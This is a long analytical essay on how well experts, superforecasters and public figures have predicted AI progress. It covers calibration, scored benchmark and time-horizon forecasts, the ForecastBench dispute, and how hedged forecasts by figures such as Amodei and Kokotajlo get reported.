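average squared error = squared error of the average forecast + variance between the forecasts.

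When experts disagree, their errors must be at least as large, on average, as their disagreement. If they judge their own uncertainty correctly, the variance they state should match their squared errors over many questions, so it must be at least as large as the variance between their forecasts. Disagreement can therefore account for at most half of the total variation, which is the sum of these two variances, and it can reach half only if the average forecast is always exactly right.

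At 51%, LEAP's experts are just past that limit. The working-hours question is barely within it. Its total standard deviation of 22 percentage points combines about 16 points of stated uncertainty with 15 points of disagreement. For the experts' stated uncertainty to be adequate, their average forecast would typically have to be off by no more than about five points, which would be impressive for a forecast of working habits five years ahead.

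This suggests, but does not prove, that the experts as a group are too sure of themselves. The variances depend on the parts of each curve below the 25th and above the 75th percentile, where Murphy and colleagues had no answers and warn that their estimates may be less reliable. If experts consider extreme outcomes more likely than the curves imply, they are less confident than they appear. The 51% also combines many questions, some of which share the same data at different dates. Forecasters can also disagree because they interpret a question differently, and the institute dropped one about AI in school classrooms because they had understood it in opposite ways.

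Nor does the test identify which experts are overconfident and, like a calibration record, it can't separate sincere error from exaggeration.

### Answers of 0% and 100%

Answers of 100% seem common in AI Impacts' surveys. When analysts pool the 2023 answers on tasks and occupations, the median researcher gives full automation a 20% chance by 2048 and an 80% chance by 2103. The middle half of researchers range from 25% to 100% for 2103, so at least a quarter appear certain of full automation by then. At least a quarter give it a 1% chance or less by 2048.

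The figures for 2048 and 2103 come from curves that analysts fitted to each researcher's three answers. The researchers weren't asked about those years. If a researcher said in 2023 that the chance would reach 50% in 20 years and 90% in 40, a gamma curve (the kind AI Impacts uses) through both points would reach 99.8% by 2103, which rounds to 100%. The curve produces this certainty because it has to approach 100% eventually, but the researcher may have meant that there was a one-in-ten chance it would never happen.

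In the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, an earlier forecasting project, a few participants put the chance of human extinction by 2100 at exactly 0%. They may have used 0% as shorthand for a very small number, but it's harder to read 100% as shorthand for 90%.

Rounding is easy to see in LEAP's own survey of disasters, reported in the Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* (2026). If AI progress is rapid, the median expert put the chance of an AI catastrophe that kills more than a tenth of humanity at 1% by 2030, 5% by 2050 and 10% by 2100. If progress is slow, the medians for the same years were 0.08%, 1% and 2%. Five of these six medians are whole percentages, probably because many experts chose exactly those numbers, and the sixth, 0.08%, would become 0% if rounded the same way.

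They have little financial reason to be more careful. An expert who believes 0.08% and says 0% adds less than one millionth to her expected Brier penalty. If she believed 70% and said 80%, she would add 0.01, more than 15,000 times as much. The difference between 0% and 0.08% barely affects the score, but it would matter a great deal to a reader planning for catastrophes.

Carelessness also accounts for some extreme answers. If a panelist enters a percentage outside the possible range, the institute replaces it with the nearest limit, which may be 0% or 100%. Its checks alter or remove fewer than 1% of forecasts in all, so this can't explain much.

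### Who might still want to shade an answer

LEAP publishes its forecasts without names, so panelists can't gain or lose public reputation from them. Extreme answers are therefore more likely to come from belief, wording or carelessness than they are in newspaper interviews, where the heads of AI companies have given much earlier dates. But an expert might still repeat a number she has already defended in public, as economists may do in anonymous surveys.

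An expert might also want to influence the published result, since Murphy and colleagues chose experts whom policymakers would be likely to consult. How much she can influence it depends on how the institute combines the answers. With 339 experts of equal weight, someone who says 100% instead of 50% raises the average by 0.15 percentage points. If her honest answer is already above the median, she can't raise the median by exaggerating. The experts who most want to raise the number are probably above the median already, so using a median gives them no reason to exaggerate.

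The institute uses medians for most questions but averages when people divide 100% among several outcomes, such as the levels of AI's impact on society. An alarmed expert could slightly raise the average for the highest level, "technology of the epoch", by putting all 100% on it. If a tenth of the panel each shifted 40 points to that level, its average would rise by four points. That would be noticeable, since the average among experts was 11% in the eighth survey, but it would take more than thirty people doing the same thing.

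In the fifth survey, the institute asked superforecasters when AI would beat their own benchmark. They had a more personal stake in this survey, because they have a reason to hope that AI will take longer. Good Judgment, the company that maintains the list of superforecasters, objected to the institute's summary of their answers. In *What Superforecasters Actually Said About ForecastBench* (2026), the company rejects the word "bullish" for their view of AI forecasting and argues that the best approach combines superforecasters with AI. It has a commercial interest in that conclusion.

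## AI milestones whose outcomes are known

Some AI forecasts can already be scored because their deadlines have passed, though forecasts about 2050 cannot. The oldest large batch comes from the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, which the Forecasting Research Institute ran with 169 participants between June and October 2022, just before the release of ChatGPT. The participants were superforecasters and domain experts, meaning specialists in AI, climate, nuclear weapons or disease. By mid-2025 the outcomes of 38 of the 172 questions were known.

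Four of those outcomes were AI results that surprised both groups. Three are scores on tests for language models: MATH (competition mathematics), MMLU (multiple-choice questions on many academic subjects) and QuALITY (questions about long passages). The fourth is a gold-medal performance at the International Mathematical Olympiad, which AI systems achieved in July 2025. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* gives the probabilities that the participants had put on what happened:

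| Result | Superforecasters | Domain experts |
|---|---|---|
| MATH score | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| MMLU score | 7.2% | 25% |
| QuALITY score | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| Olympiad gold | 2.3% | 8.6% |
| Average | 9.7% | 24.6% |

Compared with what happened, the superforecasters and the domain experts were both over-extreme, because they were too sure that progress would be slow. If we treat the four results as yes-or-no events, the superforecasters' average Brier penalty was 0.82 and the domain experts' was 0.58. A forecast of 50% each time would have scored 0.25. These forecasts were not cautious, since an expert who overstates her uncertainty moves toward 50%, and the superforecasters were far below it.

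Across all 38 questions, the superforecasters and the domain experts were about equally accurate. The gap between the best and worst groups of participants was 0.18 standard deviations, which is not statistically significant. The experts expected more change than the superforecasters, which made their forecasts more accurate on AI and less accurate on climate technology. Hydrogen made with renewable electricity cost $7.50 a kilogram in 2024, whereas the superforecasters' median forecast was $4.50 and the experts' was $3.50. For carbon dioxide captured from the air, the superforecasters' median was 0.32 million tonnes a year and the experts' was 0.60 million, but the outcome was 0.01 million.

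Individual participants did much better than a sample of educated members of the public, but they did not beat two simple rules, one that predicted no change and one that extended the current trend. Taking the median of the participants' answers improved accuracy by about one standard deviation, but the median still did not beat the trend rule.

Participants' accuracy on short-range questions had almost no correlation with their estimates of various long-term risks. Accuracy therefore didn't show whose long-range forecasts to trust, as the tournament's organisers had hoped it would. The next test is whether the philosopher Nick Bostrom will have affirmed by 2030 that AGI exists. Superforecasters gave this a 1% chance and domain experts 9%.

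### Wrong medians, narrow ranges and wide ranges

A forecaster who gives a range can make three different errors. Her median may be in the wrong place, her range may be too narrow, or her range may be too wide. Suppose she gives 80% ranges for many quantities, with equal chances of an outcome above or below each range. If the outcomes follow a bell curve, each error leaves its own pattern:

| Error | Outcomes inside the range | Above it | Below it |
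|---|---|---|---|
| None | 80% | 10% | 10% |
| Median too low by one standard deviation | 60% | 39% | 1% |
| Range half as wide as it should be | 48% | 26% | 26% |
| Range twice as wide as it should be | 99% | 0.5% | 0.5% |

Only the last row shows overstated uncertainty. A median that is too low produces more misses, nearly all of them on the same side.

One survey of AI forecasters has published the figures needed to look for these patterns. AI Digest's *How 2025 AI Forecasts Fared So Far* (2025) describes its design. Between the end of November 2024 and January 2025, 421 people predicted where AI would stand at the end of 2025. The survey recruited them mainly through social media and a newsletter, and half expected machines to outperform people at every task by 2030. They could add an 80% range to each forecast. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* compares their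 answers with the outcomes:

| Question | Median forecast | Outcome | 80% ranges containing the outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| RE-Bench (machine-learning research; human experts score 1) | 1.1 | 1.13 | 86.6% |
| SWE-bench Verified (fixing software) | 88% | 80.9% | 87.0% |
| Cybench (cybersecurity contests) | 62% | 82% | 70.0% |
| OSWorld (everyday computer tasks) | 60% | 72.6% | 85.8% |
| FrontierMath (very hard mathematics) | 40% | 40.7% | 76.5% |
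| Combined annualised revenue of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI | $16bn | $30.4bn | 57.7% |
| Americans naming technology as the country's top problem | 2% | 0.6% | 73.0% |

The medians were too low on cybersecurity, computer use and revenue, too high on software and public concern, and almost exact on the other two. Of the 906 ranges that respondents gave, 702 contained the outcome, or 77.5%, which is close to the 80% they claimed. There is no sign here that the group as a whole overstated its uncertainty. On three benchmarks more than 85% of the ranges contained the outcome, but calibrated forecasters will exceed 80% on some questions and fall short on others. (The OSWorld share may be out of date, because Epoch AI later raised the final score from 66.3%.)

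The 906 ranges concern only seven outcomes, so the close match could be luck. Ranges were also optional, and only about a third of the people who answered each question gave one. Those who did may have thought harder about their uncertainty than the rest.

The revenue forecast was the clearest failure. Many respondents expected revenue to double or triple in a year, but it grew by a factor of about 4.8. Because their median was so far off, the low share of 57.7% doesn't show that their ranges were too narrow for the growth they expected. They may have misjudged growth, been too sure of their forecasts, or both.

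The near-perfect median for FrontierMath combines early forecasts that were too low with later ones that were too high. During the survey, OpenAI announced its o3 model, which raised the best score from 2% to about 24%. The median forecast was roughly 30 points below the eventual outcome before the announcement and about 10 points above it afterwards. Fifteen forecasters on a separate page, Metaculus' *What will be the best performance on FrontierMath by December 31st 2025?* (2024), overestimated by more. Their median was 65.7%, and their middle 50% ran from 52% to 78.5%, well above the outcome of 40.7%. AI forecasters have sometimes expected faster progress than occurred, especially just after a dramatic result.

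Survey respondents also forecast whether OpenAI would raise its own ratings of the risks from its models. The median forecast was 60% for cybersecurity, 65% for autonomy and 30% for weapons such as biological ones. Epoch AI counts all three increases as having happened. The forecasts' average Brier penalty is 0.26, slightly worse than the 0.25 for answering 50% each time. The first two forecasts may have been too uncertain, but two events are too few to show that. Whether the third increase happened depends on how one reads OpenAI's rules, which changed during the year. AI Digest had expected that question to have no clear answer.

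### Ten surprises or one?

Suppose an expert gives each of ten AI milestones a 10% chance, and all ten happen. If the milestones were independent, the probability of this would have been one in ten billion, and the council should stop listening to her. But she may have reasoned that there was a 10% chance of AI progress speeding up, which would bring all ten, and that otherwise none would happen. Her ten forecasts would be the same, but the probability of all ten happening would be 10%.

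In a more realistic, intermediate case, each milestone has a 91% chance if progress speeds up and a 1% chance if it doesn't. If the chance of a speed-up is 10%, each milestone still has a 10% chance overall.

| How the milestones are related | Expected number | Chance that none happen | Chance that all ten happen |
|---|---|---|---|
| Independent | 1 | 35% | 1 in 10 billion |
| Mostly one cause | 1 | 81% | 4% |
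| Entirely one cause | 1 | 90% | 10% |

There is a standard formula for how many independent events n related events are worth when one estimates an average:

n/(1 + (n − 1)r),

where r is the correlation between any two of them. In the intermediate case r is 0.81, so the ten milestones are worth about 1.2 independent ones. A listener who counts ten failures is counting roughly the same failure ten times.

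Whether the milestones are independent matters when a listener compares two experts. Suppose a rival had given each milestone a 30% chance. If the milestones are independent, the ten results favour the rival by 3¹⁰, or 59,049, to 1. If they all have one cause, the results favour the rival by only 3 to 1. The tournament's four AI results would favour the domain experts over the superforecasters by about 65 to 1 if they were independent, and by between 2 and 4 to 1, depending on the result used, if a single cause produced all four. That is a modest reason to prefer the domain experts on AI.

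There is evidence for a common cause. Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated* reports that models trained to reason at length before answering jumped in performance and then progressed two to three times as fast as other models. This pattern appears in three measures, though a fourth shows no acceleration. Forecasters also tend to apply one view of the pace to all their answers. In the 2025 survey, people who expected more progress on one question generally expected more on the others, so a wrong view of the pace would have made them wrong in the same direction many times.

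According to Zvi Mowshowitz's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, the evaluation group METR reported in November 2026 that capabilities at Anthropic were advancing about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025, with a range of 1.3 to 3 times. The researcher Ryan Greenblatt had expected AI to speed up progress by only 1.15 to 1.3 times in 2026. Anyone who shared that expectation would probably have forecast too low on many benchmarks.

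Errors with a common cause count as fewer separate surprises, but the forecaster is still responsible for them. Each of her forecasts should have allowed for a change of pace, and a 2.3% chance of Olympiad gold barely does. Errors in different years are stronger evidence than many errors in one year, because forecasters had a chance to learn in between. If the same people's forecasts are still too low in 2022, 2024 and 2026, that is closer to three errors than one.

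### Scoring the forecasts of 2025 and 2026

In October, Benjamin Todd, a writer on AI and a member of the LEAP panel, scored 18 months of forecasts in *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* (Todd, 2026). By his account, superforecasters and the general public underestimated progress the most, AI experts underestimated it less, and only the leaders of AI companies tended to overestimate it, usually by a little. Most forecasters were right that AI would not yet have large effects on economic output or employment.

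The table lists some of the forecasts he discusses beside LEAP's own reports. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research* includes a question about LiveCodeBench Pro, a set of very hard programming problems.

| Question | Forecast | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| FrontierMath, end of 2026 | Todd: 32% | 40% by the end of 2025 and 94% by September 2026 |
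| LiveCodeBench Pro, end of 2026 | Median expert: 14%. Todd: 23% | At least 33% soon after the survey closed in December 2025 |
| Work tasks done with AI help, end of 2025 | Most forecasters: 4% | 5.7% |
| Annualised revenue of OpenAI and Anthropic, end of 2026 | Superforecasters: $90bn | $100bn by July 2026 |

The median expert had not expected a score of 33% on LiveCodeBench Pro until the end of 2030. Todd puts the best score at the end of 2025 even higher, at 53%. But the problem set changes over time, and a reader commented on the institute's report that the 33% came from solving five of 15 problems. Each additional problem adds almost seven percentage points, so a few lucky solutions could make a forecast look years too slow. The experts also disagreed, which their median does not show. The quarter of superforecasters with the highest forecasts had predicted a score of at least 60% by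 2030.

Todd reports that three of his five formal forecasts fell inside his ranges and that the two misses were both much too slow. If these were LEAP's usual ranges, which should contain the outcome half the time, three out of five is about what a calibrated forecaster would achieve. The problem was his medians. In early 2025 he couldn't tell whether the faster progress of the previous year would last, so he often chose a number halfway between the old trend and the new one. He also thought of benchmark scores as rising by equal steps, when a rise from 2% to 4% can represent as much progress as one from 10% to 20%. He corrected both mistakes by the end of 2025 and says his later forecasts were more accurate. One of them, that leading AI companies would have $225bn in annualised revenue by the end of 2026, may prove too high.

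Scoring forecasts before their deadline exaggerates how much forecasters underestimated progress. The best score on a fixed benchmark can rise but not fall, so a forecast for December can be proved too low in July, but not too high until the year ends. An October tally therefore includes forecasts that progress has already exceeded and leaves out those it may still fall short of. Todd also chose which forecasts to discuss. Neither point can explain a score of 94% where he had predicted 32%, but both make his ranking of the groups less certain than the individual misses.

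The form of a question affects how large a forecasting error appears, as in forecasts about mathematics. By Todd's account, AI seems to have solved one of the Millennium Prize problems, famous unsolved problems that each carry a $1 million reward, in September 2026. He also reports that, in a December 2024 survey of more than 1,000 AI researchers, the median date for AI solving an open problem of this kind was about 2054. His own forecast was a 7% chance by December 2027. Murphy and colleagues report that 277 experts surveyed for LEAP's *Wave 2* (2025) in August and September 2025 gave a median probability of 60% that AI would solve such a problem, or substantially help to, by 2040.

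If each group expected the same chance every year, all three forecasts gave a solution this early a probability of roughly 4% to 7%. Reaching 50% in 2054 implies about a 4% chance by September 2026, and reaching 60% by 2040 implies about 6% in the first year. The forecasts were therefore similar on this point, even though the researchers seem to have been wrong by 28 years and LEAP's experts seem to have made a reasonable forecast that came true. None of the three forecasts is strong evidence about whether the forecasters' ranges were too narrow, since events with a 5% chance sometimes happen.

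Another panelist's approach avoids some of these problems. Ajeya Cotra, a researcher at METR who came third in the 2025 survey, made ten predictions in January 2026. She gave five easier milestones about an 80% chance of happening by the end of the year and five harder ones about 20%. Planned Obsolescence's *Hurtling through 2026* (2026) reports her assessment in August that AI had finished a Pokémon game, solved the hardest problem at the Mathematical Olympiad and probably made a simple visual novel. She also counted a mathematics result "in spirit", although AI may not have been able to write the paper. She thought AI was likely to make a four-minute film by December, doubted that it would organise a child's birthday party, and considered it nowhere near organising a wedding.

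Cotra concludes that milestones are arriving 30% to 50% faster than she predicted. Her probabilities may still prove accurate. She gave five milestones an 80% chance of happening by the end of the year and five a 20% chance, so the expected number is five. The four she counted plus the film would bring the total to five. A forecaster can correctly estimate the chance that something will happen by the end of a year and still be surprised by how early it happens.

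### Forecasts of METR's time horizon

Benchmarks soon become too easy, so many forecasters now predict METR's *time horizon* instead. This is the length of task that an AI model completes with a given success rate, usually 50% or 80%, where length is the time a skilled person takes. On 20 November 2026 METR reported that time horizons on its largely software tasks were doubling about every 3.6 months. Public models had reached up to 27 hours at 50% success on a new set of harder tasks.

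LEAP asked about the 80% horizon in the spring of 2026, when the record was 1.5 hours. The median forecast for the end of the year was 3.4 hours among experts, 3.5 among superforecasters and 3 among the public. The Forecasting Research Institute reports that METR measured a model at 3 hours and 6 minutes before the survey closed. The medians were almost certainly too low. Todd's forecast of 6 hours, with a range of about 5 to 9, looked better in October. METR's figure of 27 hours uses the easier standard of 50% success, so it doesn't settle the question.

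The panel also forecast when a model would reach eight hours at 80% success. The median superforecaster said 2028, the median expert 2030 and the median member of the public 2037. In the 2022 tournament, superforecasters had expected slower AI progress than domain experts did. Here they expected faster progress, so predicting slower progress than experts doesn't seem to be a fixed trait of the group.

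In January 2026, Cotra predicted that the 50% horizon would reach 24 hours by the end of the year, with a 20% chance that it would be below 15 hours. By March she thought her forecast was too low, as she explains in *I underestimated AI capabilities again*. She had known that recent progress might be faster than the long-run trend but had raised her forecast only a little to allow for it. Yet METR's November figure of 27 hours is close to her original 24. Either progress slowed after March, or the new tasks give lower readings than the old ones.

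The second explanation is plausible, because the old measurements had become very rough. Lee (2026) notes in *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance* that METR put Claude Opus 4.6, a February model, at 12 hours but gave a range of 5 to 66 hours. If 12 hours had been exact and the horizon had doubled every 3.6 months, it would have reached about 70 hours by November. When the measurement is this uncertain, nobody can say whether a forecast of 24 hours was right or a range of 15 to 40 hours was too narrow.

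Forecasts of the doubling time erred more consistently. The AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) reports that two of the project's researchers shortened their estimates from 5.5 months after seeing new models, one to 4 months and the other to 4.5. All of these are longer than METR's figure of 3.6 months. Traders on the prediction market Manifold were closer. In March 2026 their probabilities on *What will be the METR time horizon doubling time in 2026?* implied a median just under 4 months, with an 18% chance of a doubling time below 3 months and a 5% chance of one above 7. This spread is wide, but one outcome near its middle can't show that it was too wide.

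That market copies a question from the AI Futures Project's *Forecast how AI will progress in 2026*, the successor to the 2025 survey. Participants predict benchmark scores, revenues, public opinion and how much AI speeds up work. The outcomes depend on the situation on 31 December 2026, so the survey's medians and ranges can't have a final score yet.

The same forecast can underestimate progress on METR's tasks and overestimate it on ordinary work. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) estimates how often its agents complete the company's own research tasks without help. For tasks that would take a person two to four hours, the success rate rose from 23% in March to 46% in October. For tasks of four to eight hours, it rose from 13% to 35%. By this measure, the 50% horizon was below four hours in October, compared with 27 hours on METR's tasks in November. Success also varied by type of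 work. Agents succeeded at 79% of tasks that involved monitoring the training of a model, but only 25% of those that involved writing code to run one.

Naam, in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, uses such data to argue that forecasts based on METR's chart greatly overstate what AI can do in real workplaces, and that the gap is growing. METR's tasks are self-contained and have answers that a computer can check, while real work is messier. OpenAI's success rates still at least doubled in seven months, which is rapid progress. But an expert who gave a late date because she was thinking of whole jobs shouldn't be counted as wrong when a model does well on self-contained tasks. Cotra similarly notes that she chose her own milestones partly because they were easy to specify, which also makes them easier for AI.

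### The dispute over ForecastBench

The dispute over LEAP's fifth survey concerns ForecastBench, the Forecasting Research Institute's own test of forecasting accuracy. Asked when AI would beat superforecasters on it, the median superforecaster said 2028, the median expert 2030 and the median member of the public 2033. In February 2026 the institute's summary called superforecasters "the most bullish group" on this kind of progress, meaning the most optimistic about how fast it would come.

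Many of the panelists expected AI to pass the test soon partly because they thought it was a poor test, and Good Judgment objected that the institute's summary left this out. The human scores come from a single exercise in 2024. Many questions concern weather, sport or finance, where AI can use large amounts of data. And since several AI systems take the test every two weeks, one of them will eventually pass by luck. The institute's full report included such doubts, while the summary said that people disagreed about the milestone's importance but not why.

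The superforecasters did give the earliest median date, so "most bullish" describes their answers to the question they were asked. But a reader would probably take it to mean that superforecasters expect AI to match their judgement soon, which few of the panelists believed and many denied.

In July the institute published new results in *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench*. The post doesn't respond to the complaint about "bullish", but it accepts part of the criticism behind it, warning that comparisons with the 2024 scores become less reliable over time and announcing a new round with superforecasters for the autumn. By July, several AI systems were statistically indistinguishable from superforecasters. The best system was also ahead of them on questions from prediction markets, where Good Judgment might have expected human judgement to matter more.

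Good Judgment's *Not So Fast* (2026) answered within weeks. The 2024 superforecasters worked largely alone and rarely updated their forecasts, whereas the company's teams discuss and revise theirs. Some of the "market" questions, such as whether Messi would outscore Ronaldo at the World Cup, could be answered from sports data. AI systems might also be copying market prices. An earlier model's forecasts correlated at 0.994 with the prices it had seen. As a counterexample, the company says its superforecasters gave a 100% chance of an American interest rate cut in September 2025, while the market gave a little over 90%. They were right, but forecasting 100% instead of 92% lowers the Brier penalty on one event by only 0.006.

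Good Judgment also pointed out that professional forecasters on Metaculus had beaten AI systems "by a large margin" in every quarterly contest. That margin has since almost disappeared. Wilson (2026), in *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results*, reports that ten professionals led a team of the ten best AI systems by 0.26 points per question, down from 20 points in the second quarter of 2025. This lead is far from statistically significant, although professionals took the top four individual places. In a separate contest that ended in September 2026, AI systems came first, second and fifth, according to the Hindustan Times' *Artificial intelligence now beats some of the best human forecasters*.

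These contests use current human forecasts, so the objection about old scores doesn't apply. They make it likely that even the superforecasters' median of 2028 was too late as a forecast of when AI would match good human forecasters on short-range questions. They can't show when AI will match teams of superforecasters on the long-range questions that Good Judgment's clients ask, because few of those questions have outcomes yet.

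## Named public forecasts about AI

Surveys about AI usually publish answers without names. Heads of AI companies, scenario writers and well-known sceptics make forecasts under their own names, and may gain money, influence or readers if people believe them. The public can also hold them to their past forecasts.

### AI-written code

In March 2025 Dario Amodei, head of the AI company Anthropic, spoke at the Council on Foreign Relations, a New York think tank. According to the transcript, he described a world "where AI is writing 90 percent of the code" and said "I think we'll be there in three to six months". He added that AI may be producing "essentially all" code within a year. He gave no probability for either date. He was "maybe 70 or 80 percent" confident in his broader forecast of AI equal to a country of brilliant remote workers.

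Amodei did not say whose code he meant or how to count it. Seven months later, the AI safety group Redwood Research checked the forecast in *Is 90% of code at Anthropic being written by AIs?*, reading it generously as a claim about Anthropic alone. It estimated that AI wrote about half of the lines added to the company's shared code, and about 90% on a minority of teams. Counting scripts that people run once and throw away would bring the company-wide share closer to 90%. Amodei had told an interviewer that the forecast was "absolutely true" within Anthropic. When the interviewer asked whether that meant all its code, he said "on many teams".

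Redwood Research treats Amodei's "three to six months" as roughly a 65% chance within six months. The prediction did not come true in that time. A rival who had said 20% would have given that outcome an 80% chance, compared with Amodei's 35%, so the result favours the rival by only 2.3 to 1. The Information asked Anthropic's chatbot, Claude, to grade the forecast, and Claude gave it an F.

The forecast looked better in January 2026, when Fortune (2026) quoted Boris Cherny of Anthropic as saying that AI generated "pretty much 100%" of the company's code. If so, Anthropic reached the forecast 90% less than five months late, and reached "essentially all" within the year. A blogger at Daring Fireball had saved the quotation for a year, expecting to laugh at it. In *Claim Chowder* (2026), he concluded that AI might well be writing 90% of all new lines of code, and objected mainly that Amodei's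 claim was too facile.

Amodei later called the share of lines "a very weak criterion". He said that people had confused it with the share of whole engineering tasks that AI completes and with a fall in demand for engineers. But a forecaster who grades his own vague forecast can choose the most flattering measure afterwards. Cotra, by contrast, registered her forecasts in AI Digest's 2025 survey, whose organisers determined the outcomes. In Planned Obsolescence she reports that her forecasts were somewhat too high on benchmarks and much too low on revenue.

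### A "country of geniuses in a datacenter"

Amodei uses this phrase for AI that, among other things, matches Nobel Prize winners intellectually and can use any computer interface that people use for work. His dates for it have come with various qualifications:

- In a 2024 essay he thought it could emerge as early as 2026 but might take "much longer", as reported in The Decoder's *Anthropic CEO thinks AGI in 2026 is possible*.
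- In February 2025, in a statement from Anthropic on an AI summit in Paris, he wrote "Possibly by 2026 or 2027 (and almost certainly no later than 2030)".
- In January 2026 Amodei, in *The Adolescence of Technology*, wrote that it could be as little as one to two years away, but "could also be considerably further out".
- In February 2026 he told the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, in *Dario Amodei — "We are near the end of the exponential"*, that he was at 90% for ten years. He had a "50/50" hunch that it would take one to two years, or maybe one to three.

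The last two statements are hard to reconcile with "almost certainly no later than 2030". Later in the same interview, Amodei gave his ten-year figure as "99%, 95%". If we take an even chance by early 2029 and assume the remaining doubt then shrinks at a steady rate, his figures imply a chance of roughly 70% to 80% by the end of 2030. He may have become less sure during the year, or he may have meant a lower probability by "almost certainly" than most readers would assume.

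Patel also asked why Anthropic wasn't buying far more computing power if such AI was so close. Amodei replied that such a purchase would bankrupt the company if revenue came even a year later than planned. Anthropic's restraint doesn't show that Amodei privately expects a later date, although spending is stronger evidence of belief than words, as it was when the geologist sold her house. If he thinks there is a 50% chance of being late, and being late would ruin the company, he should hold back even if he believes his forecast.

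No outcome can refute "possibly by 2026 or 2027", and the 2030 limit is four years away. Anthropic made a firmer claim in 2025, when it said it expected such systems in late 2026 or early 2027. That date is now close, but people may disagree about whether AI has met the definition.

### How "possibly" becomes "will"

The Decoder kept both halves of Amodei's 2024 forecast in its headline, but other outlets dropped the qualifications. The headline of a news story republished as Kowatek's *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei warns* changed the Paris statement to "AI will match 'country of geniuses' by 2026". Three days after the talk on code, *Tech leaders at Anthropic, IBM, and Meta warn that AI is coming* (Fore, 2025) reported without qualification that AI would be writing 90% of code in three to six months. Its photo caption also changed "may" to "will" in the forecast about AI writing all code within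 a year.

On the same day in January 2026, one article in Fortune (2026) reported that powerful AI "may materialize as soon as" the next one to two years, and another in Fortune (2026) reported that human-level AI will arrive within the next two. Amodei made a similar change in the February interview when he recalled his 2024 essay as saying "we'll get that in 2026, maybe 2027", though he called this a hunch.

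A probability can also get lost when the forecaster has published it in full. Daniel Kokotajlo is one of the authors of *AI 2027*, a scenario from April 2025 in which AI speeds up its own development. The philosopher Toby Ord describes Kokotajlo's current forecast in Forethought's *Broad Timelines* (2026). It concerns AI at least as good as top human experts at virtually all cognitive tasks, and it supports several very different sentences:

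| A true summary of Kokotajlo's forecast | Year |
|---|---|
| "It could come as soon as ..." (10% chance by then) | 2027 |
| "The most likely single year is ..." (27% chance by then) | 2028 |
| "There is an even chance that it comes by ..." | 2030 |
| "It may well come after ..." (more than 10% chance) | 2050 |

The most likely year comes so early because the remaining probability is spread thinly over many later years. An expert who wants to alarm or reassure people can choose which of these sentences to say without misstating her belief, and her calibration record won't show her choice. Ord observes that both AI enthusiasts and people who fear extinction tend to talk about the early dates, because those would matter most. More conservative voices tend to talk about the later ones, because they are more probable.

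### Revisions to *AI 2027*

Many outlets reported *AI 2027* as a sharp prediction. According to Ord, Kokotajlo's median had been 2027 a few years earlier, but by the time of writing, 2027 had become an illustrative early case. The project's April 2025 forecast gave a rough median of 2028 for a "superhuman coder", an AI that can do any coding task the best engineer at a leading company does, but faster and more cheaply.

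Eli Lifland, another co-author, later published a model whose medians were May 2031 for an automated coder, March 2032 for a superhuman AI researcher and July 2034 for superintelligence. The date for an automated coder had moved about three years later in less than a year. In early 2026 Lifland's colleagues revised in the other direction, shortening their estimates of how long METR's time horizon takes to double.

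These revisions show that the authors respond to evidence, but also that the evidence does little to constrain their dates. Thomas Kwa, a METR researcher, points out that one setting in the later model, which determines how sharply growth in the time horizon accelerates, can move the forecast date for the automated coder from 2028 to 2050. There is little data on what that setting should be, so an author could choose a defensible value that gives an early or a late date, whether deliberately or not.

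### A sceptic's forecast and a wider tally

Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist and prominent critic of claims about AI, predicted in 2025 that no single system would solve more than four tasks on a list named after him and the policy researcher Miles Brundage by the end of the year. He added that he "wouldn't be shocked" if none were reliably solved. Jessica Taylor judged him correct in *2025 in AI predictions*, since AI could perhaps manage the reading task but not four tasks.

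The result is weaker evidence for Marcus's general view than it may seem. He gave no probability, and a moderate who expected AI to solve two or three of the tasks would also have been right. The forecast covered only 2025, so it doesn't support scepticism about 2026. For 2026, he predicted that domestic robots would be "all demo and very little product", which leaves a lot of room for argument about whether the prediction came true.

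Taylor assessed twelve forecasts about AI in 2025, and nine predicted more than happened. She warns that her sample is unrepresentative, because people who expect impressive results soon are more likely to make notable near-term predictions. Todd, by contrast, found that most forecasters in surveys and panels underestimated progress. Counting hits and misses also doesn't show how close the misses were. For example, one forecaster gave a 60% chance that an OpenAI model would solve a Millennium Prize problem in 2025. Taylor marks this as false, but AI seems to have solved one about nine months after the deadline.

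### Do incentives favour early dates?

Taylor argued in a 2019 essay, *The AI Timelines Scam*, that social and financial pressures push forecasts of advanced AI toward early dates. A company that seems close to a breakthrough attracts investment, and a charity that warns of imminent danger attracts donations. If people also believe it is dangerous to discuss how the technology might work, they have a reason not to show outsiders their evidence. Taylor's argument doesn't require anyone to lie, because these pressures can shape what people sincerely believe.

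In *Consider chilling out in 2028*, Valentine (2025) thinks that communities worried about AI have spent about two decades trying to frighten people into action. He suspects that some of the alarm expresses private distress more than a judgement about AI. He compares the alarm to a Shepard tone, a sound that loops but seems to keep rising. If 2028 feels much like 2025, he expects people to say that timelines were slightly longer than they had thought but that AGI is still just around the corner. He proposes that they stop at that point and reconsider.

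A predicted date that keeps moving back is weaker evidence of bad faith than it seems. Suppose a forecaster honestly thinks that AGI has a 29% chance of arriving in any given year. She will say that there is about an even chance of it arriving within two years, and she will repeat that forecast each year that AGI doesn't arrive. By her estimate, there is a 25% chance that four years will pass without AGI. If they do, listeners should increasingly doubt her 29% figure, but they can't infer that she was insincere.

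The first commenter to reply to Valentine's post objects to his choice of year. Most people the commenter knows with fairly short timelines think 2032 to 2037 is the most likely period, so an uneventful 2028 would not contradict them. Even Kokotajlo gives a 28% chance by January 2029. If a sceptic gives 5% and nothing happens by then, that outcome favours the sceptic over Kokotajlo by about 1.3 to 1. Valentine also recognises that a warning may prevent what it predicts, as the geologist's warning might if the council drained the slope.

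Other forecasters have motives too. Universities and think tanks offer guidance, which more people want when a technology seems both promising and dangerous. AI researchers who remember how funding collapsed after earlier promises failed may prefer a late date because it sounds responsible. A sceptic can build an audience by arguing that other people's claims are exaggerated. Taylor answers that distortions in both directions can exist without being equally strong. That is true, but her essay doesn't measure the pressure on either side.

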